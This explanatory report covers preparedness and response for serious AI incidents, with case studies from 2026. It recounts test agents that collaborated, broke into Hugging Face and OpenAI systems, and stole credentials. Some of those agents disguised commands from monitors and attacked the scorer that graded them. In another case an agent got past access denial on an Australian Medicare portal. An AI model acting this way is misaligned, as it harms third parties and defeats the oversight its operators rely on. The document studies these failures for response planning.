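# Preparing for and responding to serious AI incidents

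## What it means to be prepared for a serious AI incident

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm. An attacker may have tampered with the system, a user may have used it to cause harm, or the system may have acted harmfully without being told to. Being prepared means that governments and AI companies have already set up ways to notice such an event, stop it, repair the damage and warn others. This preparation assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, likewise assumes that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

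Most of the vocabulary comes from cybersecurity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued guidance on computer security incidents since 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). Guidance for AI incidents is much newer, and NIST has yet to write much of it.

### Three kinds of incident

*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) divides the cases in the public AI Incident Database into attacks on AI systems, misuse, and accidents or malfunctions.

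In an attack, the AI system is the target. For example, someone might plant instructions in a web page so that a model reading the page follows them, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

In misuse, a person does harm with a system that is working as its developer intended. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, gives the example of a state that opens several accounts with an AI provider and runs hacking operations through them.

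An AI system can take harmful actions on its own, without an attacker or a malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that can use tools and act on its own towards a goal.) TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The writer, a co-founder of a security vendor, thinks the real number is above 80, but that is a personal tally.

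US agencies now call the more serious cases of this sort "SI control incidents." *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines them as incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that break the limits set by their operator. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. This report uses the shorter term "control incident." The most serious form is loss of control, where human oversight no longer constrains the system at all.

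The boundaries between these kinds of incident are not always clear. A model hijacked by prompt injection may behave exactly like one that has gone astray unprompted, but NIST, NSA and CISA treat the hijacked model as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. Misuse can also count as an attack. If a user gets round guardrails that the provider built to refuse a request, McGregor would call that a security incident. One event can also be a different kind of incident for each organisation involved. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face, whose staff had to deal with it whatever the intruder's motive or nature.

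It is still useful to distinguish misuse by people from misbehavior by an AI agent, because the remedies differ. A provider can stop someone who is misusing an AI system by closing their account, but that won't stop an agent that is misbehaving inside the provider's own test environment.

Older statistics are a poor guide to whether future AI incidents will involve an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, but that sample predates today's agents and includes only failures that reached the press.

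### Incident, near miss, emergency, crisis

Cybersecurity staff deal with many events but few incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's guide, SP 800-61r3. It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. It becomes a cybersecurity incident when it actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or when it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or security policy.

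A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could easily have done so. For example, an agent might find an unguarded route out of its test environment, and an engineer might close the route before the agent uses it. NIST, NSA and CISA classify such cases separately from control incidents, as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. The cybersecurity definition of an incident already includes imminent danger, so the same event could be an "incident" to a company's security team and a "near miss" to the team that handles AI agents. Companies that use one reporting form for both teams will need to decide which term to use.

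Whether an incident is an emergency or a crisis depends on the level of authority needed to handle it. An emergency requires urgent action by people outside the organisation where it began, usually public authorities. A crisis threatens a country's essential functions or public order and requires decisions by ministers or heads of government. There is no agreed threshold between the two. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold in companies' safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. In the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants who had no agreed trigger for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Legal definitions of a serious incident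 add further thresholds, which vary by jurisdiction.

### The response cycle

Until 2025, NIST described incident response as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that informed further preparation. The model suited a time when incidents were rare and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues explain that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they reorganized NIST's guide around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing cyber risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Organizations apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them, rather than waiting until the incident is over.

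In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA arranged their advice on AI agents under five headings that build on this framework: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

*Prepare* covers the inventory of systems, the safeguards around them, and a policy on who does what. The most important part of that policy is the list of roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, because a responder who has to seek permission at night loses critical hours. Many organisations also write playbooks, which set out the steps for a given kind of incident.

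*Detect* means finding signs of trouble and working out whether they amount to an incident. A strange login may be an employee on holiday.

*Respond* includes collecting evidence, limiting the damage and looking for the cause. For AI systems, finding the cause can take weeks, according to Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a technology investor with close ties to US intelligence agencies. She recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, to settle what to do with the system during the search. Her list of policy topics also includes whether to keep watching the activity to learn from it or to cut it off, which responders find hard to decide under pressure.

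*Recover* restores the affected systems. With AI agents, the operator also has to check that containment holds before letting them run again, because a model that misbehaved once may do so again after a restart. Restoring a server from a clean backup, by contrast, gets rid of an intruder's software.

Reporting should not wait until the other steps are finished, even though *Report* is the last of the five headings. SP 800-61r3 includes notification in detection, response and recovery. A company that followed the headings in strict order would fix its own systems before warning victims.

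### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they were the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in May 2026 to separate them. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities:

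| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Who to whom | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| What for | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

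A company shares information when it tells competitors about a new way to bypass safeguards, reports when it notifies a regulator that someone used the method to cause harm, and responds when it blocks the method and traces the accounts behind it. The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses fit best under information sharing, because a legal duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm regulators and make companies wary of talking to one another.

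The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they would be expected to prefer narrow duties. A regulator might well want reports of near misses too, since these can show where the next incident will come from. The Forum also points out that a duty to report incidents does not create an ability to respond to them, which is true regardless of its members' interests. An authority can have a reporting form, a deadline and a fine for late reports, but no staff who know what to do when a report arrives on a weekend. The Forum recommends that authorities build up staff, protocols and internal coordination alongside the reporting duty, in proportion to the number and severity of incidents they expect.

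Much of the lawmaking so far has focused on reporting. The Future Society, an advocacy group, notes that California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### Why AI incidents are harder to handle

Raunak and Cihon asked a NIST workshop in May 2026 whether AI incidents differ from those that existing guidance covers. In part, they do not. Anthropic attributed its 2026 incidents mainly to faulty test set-ups and operational mistakes, according to TechRadar. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation, an error any security engineer would recognise. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises organisations to build on their existing response teams. However, five features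 of AI incidents strain those teams.

Preparedness depends partly on speed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move too fast for human responders. People have also been very slow to detect and report incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. In both cases, faster responders could not have helped until someone knew about the incident.

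The number of agents can also make an incident harder to contain. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once, each with its own passwords and access to its own set of online services. The standard first step in a cyber incident is to disconnect the infected machine from the network. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that this may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Responders therefore also have to revoke the agent's credentials and permissions. If there are many agents, they must do this for every one, which requires a list of them all. Computer worms posed a similar problem decades ago, but unlike a worm, which follows a fixed program, an agent can try another route when the first is blocked.

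Investigators also struggle to reproduce what happened. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an investigator who reruns the conversation may see nothing wrong. The evidence therefore has to come from records made at the time, and ordinary security logs may miss the relevant part. For critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026) argues that responders should investigate prompts, outputs, data sources, tool permissions and even decision authority, as well as the model itself. But prompts and outputs can contain private or secret material, and workshop participants saw a conflict between preserving evidence and protecting people's information.

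Incidents are harder to contain when they involve a model that anyone can download. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If a company serves a model only through its own computers, it can withdraw a faulty version or block a user. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so the response has to concentrate on protecting the targets. RAND adds that people can modify such models with little oversight, which makes trouble harder to detect.

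Last, different organisations control different parts of the response. If a hospital uses an AI agent for scheduling, for example, the developer understands the model, a cloud provider may hold the logs, and the hospital decides whether it can manage without the agent for a day. Nelson and colleagues already advise organisations to write this division into contracts, including who may switch a service off. AI adds more parties, and ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contract terms on audit rights, notification and evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

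NIST concluded from the workshop that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI" (quoted in MeriTalk). This is the judgement of some 400 practitioners, not a measurement, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI but has set no deadline.

### A working test of capacity

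Governments and companies describe their preparations in terms of strategies, frameworks and commitments, but it is hard to tell from these what would happen in a serious incident. This report therefore counts a capacity as existing only if a named body has the authority to act, technical access, enough staff and a rehearsed procedure.

Authority means that the body can order or carry out the action, such as taking a model offline, without first having to establish that it is allowed to. Access means access to the logs, systems and technical contacts that the action requires, which in AI often belong to a private company. Enough staff means enough people to sustain an investigation that can last for weeks, and to handle a second incident if one occurs. The rehearsal matters because people tend not to notice faults in a procedure, like the missing trigger in RAND's exercises, just by reading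 it.

Other standards are more lenient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have arrangements to coordinate, whether they have held AI exercises since 2024, and whether they review incidents afterwards. These criteria are sensible and outsiders can check them, but a country could meet them all with a coordinating committee that has no power over AI companies and no access to their systems.

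The stricter test can understate preparedness because some of what it requires is secret. If an intelligence agency has secretly rehearsed shutting down a data centre, an outside observer would wrongly record a gap. The test also doesn't specify which capacities a country needs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes state capacity as the bottleneck in a crisis, and found no existing resource that maps a wide range of AI scenarios to the response each would require.

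## How AI incidents in 2026 were found, contained and disclosed

Two incidents in 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to follow the response almost day by day. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, different OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Many of the dates come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incidents were perceived. Hugging Face, the Australian government and two outside research groups provide a partial check.

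### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, says the company disables some safeguards for such tests to see everything a model can do, and relies on isolated computers to contain the agents. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an unnamed research model, which was trained to be persistent and did most of the damage.

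OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before it reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

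The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC an agent was on the internet again.

The July responders fixed a security fault without realizing that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. OpenAI writes that the significance of the messages was "not apparent" to the leaders of the response, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios' account fits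 the 27 June alert better, since staff saw the activity that day, knew which test it came from and let the test continue.

### Detection and attribution

On Saturday 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. According to OpenAI, within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, the agents had expanded their access from a single machine to administrator level in several clusters.

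Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring software, a system that uses a language model to separate real alarms from daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". The blogger Dubach says the company cut off access on Monday 13 July, so the agents probably operated without interference for most of the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which supports this inference.

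Hugging Face staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company published a notice on 16 July, before it had finished working out whether the intruder had reached customer data, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's later finding that the intruder had reached five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test the agents were trying to pass.

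During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because a responder who submits attack code looks much like an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

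They learned from the analysis what the intruder had done, but they still did not know which model was behind it or who was running it. Schneier, a security writer, points out that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The notice of 16 July did not rule out that such a model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems started the investigation that explained the break-in. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third party, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had also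 found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

Each company therefore had part of the information, and they found the link once they compared what they knew. They might have found it three days sooner if their first conversation, on 17 July, had covered technical evidence as well as customer data.

OpenAI publicly identified its models as being behind the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI's own dates support their account.

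### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained control of a research cluster.

OpenAI then widened the shutdown in stages. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and sharply restricted the research systems' access to outside networks. By 23 July it had shut down the jobs using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed. Reaching the last known copy took ten days from the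 alert, even though every copy was on the company's own computers.

It is less clear who had the authority to order all this. On 27 June the on-call staff had advised against stopping the test, apparently without the matter going any higher. OpenAI now plans to settle who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart when a model misbehaves, which suggests it had no firm rules on these points. By this report's standard, OpenAI's capacity in July was incomplete because, although it had access and a large staff, its procedure did not fit the case.

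OpenAI announced a broader, two-week pause on 18 August. It covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models intended for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. By then the agents behind the attack had been offline for weeks, so the pause played no part in containing them. It gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards, which it says it was doing partly because of the incident and partly because of the capabilities of Astra, its next model.

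### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine why the agents had behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had noted gaps. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

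They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. From these they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues differ from OpenAI on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical account describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check whether they had obtained the answer legitimately. Better protection for the answers would do little to prevent attacks made for that reason.

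The two accounts also seem to conflict on how reliable the evidence is. Wijk and colleagues report that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The accounts may describe different records. Anyone investigating a future incident will need to know which records an agent can alter, and will need a copy that is protected from the agent.

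OpenAI set a narrow scope for the investigation. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The outside researchers therefore could not establish why the June alert had failed to stop the test, or whether the new safeguards work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

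They acknowledge two further weaknesses. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because the transcripts were so long. They also worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would help with consistency, but it would not give the researchers any power to demand records. A regulator would probably start with the questions OpenAI left out of scope.

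### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia, in what the company calls an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was denied access to some information on the Medicare web portal, but got around this and opened public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. The portal mainly holds statistics on health spending. The government and OpenAI say they have no evidence that the agent reached patient data.

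OpenAI learned of the Medicare access only in August, through a review of its agents' past behaviour that it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the access might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July. That was 36 days after an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system and 48 days before the government learned of that entry.

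OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The company says it discovered the access in August, so it knew for 10 to 40 days before giving notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised this delay with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

News of the breach then spread slowly within the government. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, reported it to the Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre five days later, on 15 September. Albanese told the public on 23 September, while in New York. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra.

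By September the agent had long finished its task, so containment focused on the portal. The minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved from the ageing system to the government's newer, better-protected data site. A taskforce began reviewing whether existing procedures suit AI incidents. The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation that also covered three other health and crime-statistics sites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with those three sites appeared "entirely normal".

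The Australian investigators can examine their own servers, but OpenAI holds the record of what the agent was trying to do. The company says it is giving technical support. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI let them. A government investigating an intrusion into its own systems starts with less access than they had.

### The intervals compared

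The table counts days from the agents' first entry into the systems concerned.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim became aware | 2 days, through its own monitoring | 84 days, through OpenAI |
| OpenAI detected suspicious activity | 8 days | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 9 days | 84 days |
| The public learned of the incident | 5 days, from Hugging Face | 97 days, from the prime minister |
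| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 10 days | 97 days |

OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents in either case while they were breaking into someone else's system. Hugging Face was a technically strong company facing a very noisy intruder, and it still lost most of a weekend. The Medicare agent did far less, so there was less to notice. Anthropic's fabricated police tip, another quiet event, also went unnoticed for weeks. Three cases are too few for an average, but they suggest that a small incident can stay hidden much longer than a large one. Catching small incidents could let a developer learn about a problem while it has done little harm.

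OpenAI's speed in giving notice also varied widely. It told Hugging Face within a day of connecting its agents with the break-in. By then Hugging Face had gone public, the police had a report, and there were stolen credentials to cancel. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI was asking, and the company took weeks to give notice. Reporting deadlines matter most in cases like this, when neither publicity nor an urgent technical problem forces a company to disclose.

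### The developers' defence

OpenAI says that its models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve their assigned problem. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. One of his employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. That is hard to accept, because the transcripts OpenAI quotes show an agent reasoning that its use of a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and then returning to its goal.

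Good intentions may not rule out legal liability. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet.

OpenAI also argues that the test conditions were unusual. The agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and the company later found that its production set-up can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests, run after it knew what to look for, and the outside researchers did not check them. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the people who received the alert let the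 test continue.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents influencing one another. The Medicare case weakens that argument, because that agent was looking up statistics and nobody had asked it to attack anything. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic attributes its own cases to faulty test set-ups and operational mistakes, a more ordinary explanation that is perhaps easier to act on.

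OpenAI said of the Medicare incident that its models "took actions we did not intend" and saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Marles agreed that the impact was "relatively minor". Albanese complained about the delay, which he called "way too long", and the small scale of the damage does not resolve that complaint.

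## Deciding when an incident calls for an emergency response

When OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June 2026, they apparently had no rule for which signs were serious enough to stop it or to wake a senior manager. Such a rule, called a threshold, sets out in advance which events go to people with more authority and how sure the person on duty must be before passing them on.

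If a threshold is too high, a grave event continues until the damage is done, and if it is too low, the people who receive the alarms get so many that they stop taking them seriously. The harm from each mistake depends on what the alarm sets off. Calling a duty manager causes little disruption, so weak evidence can justify it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use, or assembling ministers at night, is disruptive. It therefore makes sense to have several thresholds, with the lowest ones for the least disruptive actions.

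The person on duty must also be able to apply the rule using what they know in the first hour. A threshold based on the number of people injured is of little use to an engineer who can see only what the model did.

### What the law counts as serious

AI laws in the EU, California and New York define which incidents companies must report. These definitions also affect emergency responses, because a government can rarely start one before it hears of the incident.

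The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance on reporting. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have a separate reporting duty under the Act, which the draft guidance does not cover, according to the law firm Freshfields. They can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) instead.

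California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted, defines a "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York adopted almost the same wording in the final version of its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

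| | Events that qualify | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though for fundamental rights the breach itself is enough |
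| EU Code of Practice | The same events, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | Yes, though for cybersecurity the breach itself is enough |
| California SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes |
| | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
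| | A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same events as in California | As in California |

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

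Deception is the only event that the two state laws require a company to report before anyone is harmed. The company must report it only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk." Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their commands during a test designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. A company's lawyers and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a few disguised commands materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

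SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in the table governs reports to the state. The other, in the law's whistleblower protections, also counts theft of model weights that damages property without hurting anyone. If thieves used a stolen model to take $100 million from a bank, the theft of the model would meet the whistleblower definition but not the reporting one.

New York at first chose a much lower threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a "safety incident" to include a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the escape of its weights, and the critical failure of a control. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. According to DWT, Hochul objected that the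 bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the legislature replaced the definition with California's. The change made the duty easier to apply but removed most of the early warning that the original definition would have provided.

The EU's Code goes further towards early warning than any other text adopted so far. A company that signs it must report a harm or breach even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to it. However, the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. A company might therefore argue that a breach with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The Code also defines near misses, but companies need to mention them only as background when they report a serious incident.

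### A test in eight steps

Legal definitions sort incidents into those a company must report and those it need not. They do not settle what the authority should do next. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a procedure for one such decision, whether an incident needs an international response. They drew its criteria from AI law and from the rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, cybersecurity and finance. An assessor works through eight questions:

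1. **AI causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? If AI played no part, the assessment ends.
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems? If so, the assessment also ends.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough to escalate without proof of harm.
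4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. **Cross-border spread.** Does containment require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Has one country suffered permanent damage that affects others? The assessor considers separately whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and undo the effects on society.
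8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries?

The decision has three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate their response. This outcome follows from any of the conditions for immediate escalation, or from severe harm combined with cross-border spread. *Alert* means that other countries should receive information or offer support, usually because of a near miss. *Discard* means that no international response is necessary, although the incident may still be an emergency at home.

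Gomez and colleagues left the question of intent out of the procedure because responders can rarely establish intent in the first hours and the answer would not change whether countries need to coordinate. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI and the outside researchers still disagreed about the agents' motive six weeks after the attack.

### Ten incidents on paper

Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten incidents. They considered what evidence was available at different times, then varied the details of each case to see when the result would change.

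Five incidents were rated *escalate*. In one, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, mass-produced sexualised images of real people. The others were psychological harm to chatbot users, a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data.

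Two incidents were classified as *alert*. In the first, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens from it. In the second, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The remaining three were classified as *discard*. Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets fell under the exclusion for military systems. OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI was not a cause of the shooting. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

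The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the questions. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is supposed to trigger escalation before anyone is harmed, but the assessor reaches that question only after finding that AI played a part. When police stop a plot early, the proof of AI's involvement may be in chat records that only the AI company holds. Adding confidence levels to the first question could allow the assessment to continue on a strong suspicion. The EU Code's standard of reasonable likelihood is one possible threshold.

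Two of the five escalations also depend on a generous reading of the rules. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of the severity scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for adding up the scores. The researchers still treated the combined harm as severe, and point out that regulators had done the same. An assessor who followed the written rule strictly might have escalated only three incidents.

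The people who designed the procedure ran this desk exercise themselves, choosing the incidents and judging whether the results were right. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group of participants. The exercise also covered only ten cases, all already notorious, so it cannot show how often the procedure would raise a false alarm over the thousands of minor faults that companies see. The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of grave incidents caught to anyone who has to staff an emergency line.

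### Why serious incidents go unnoticed

The exercise is more persuasive about the weaknesses of existing law. Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in the AI Act and SB 53 that they expect to leave serious incidents undetected.

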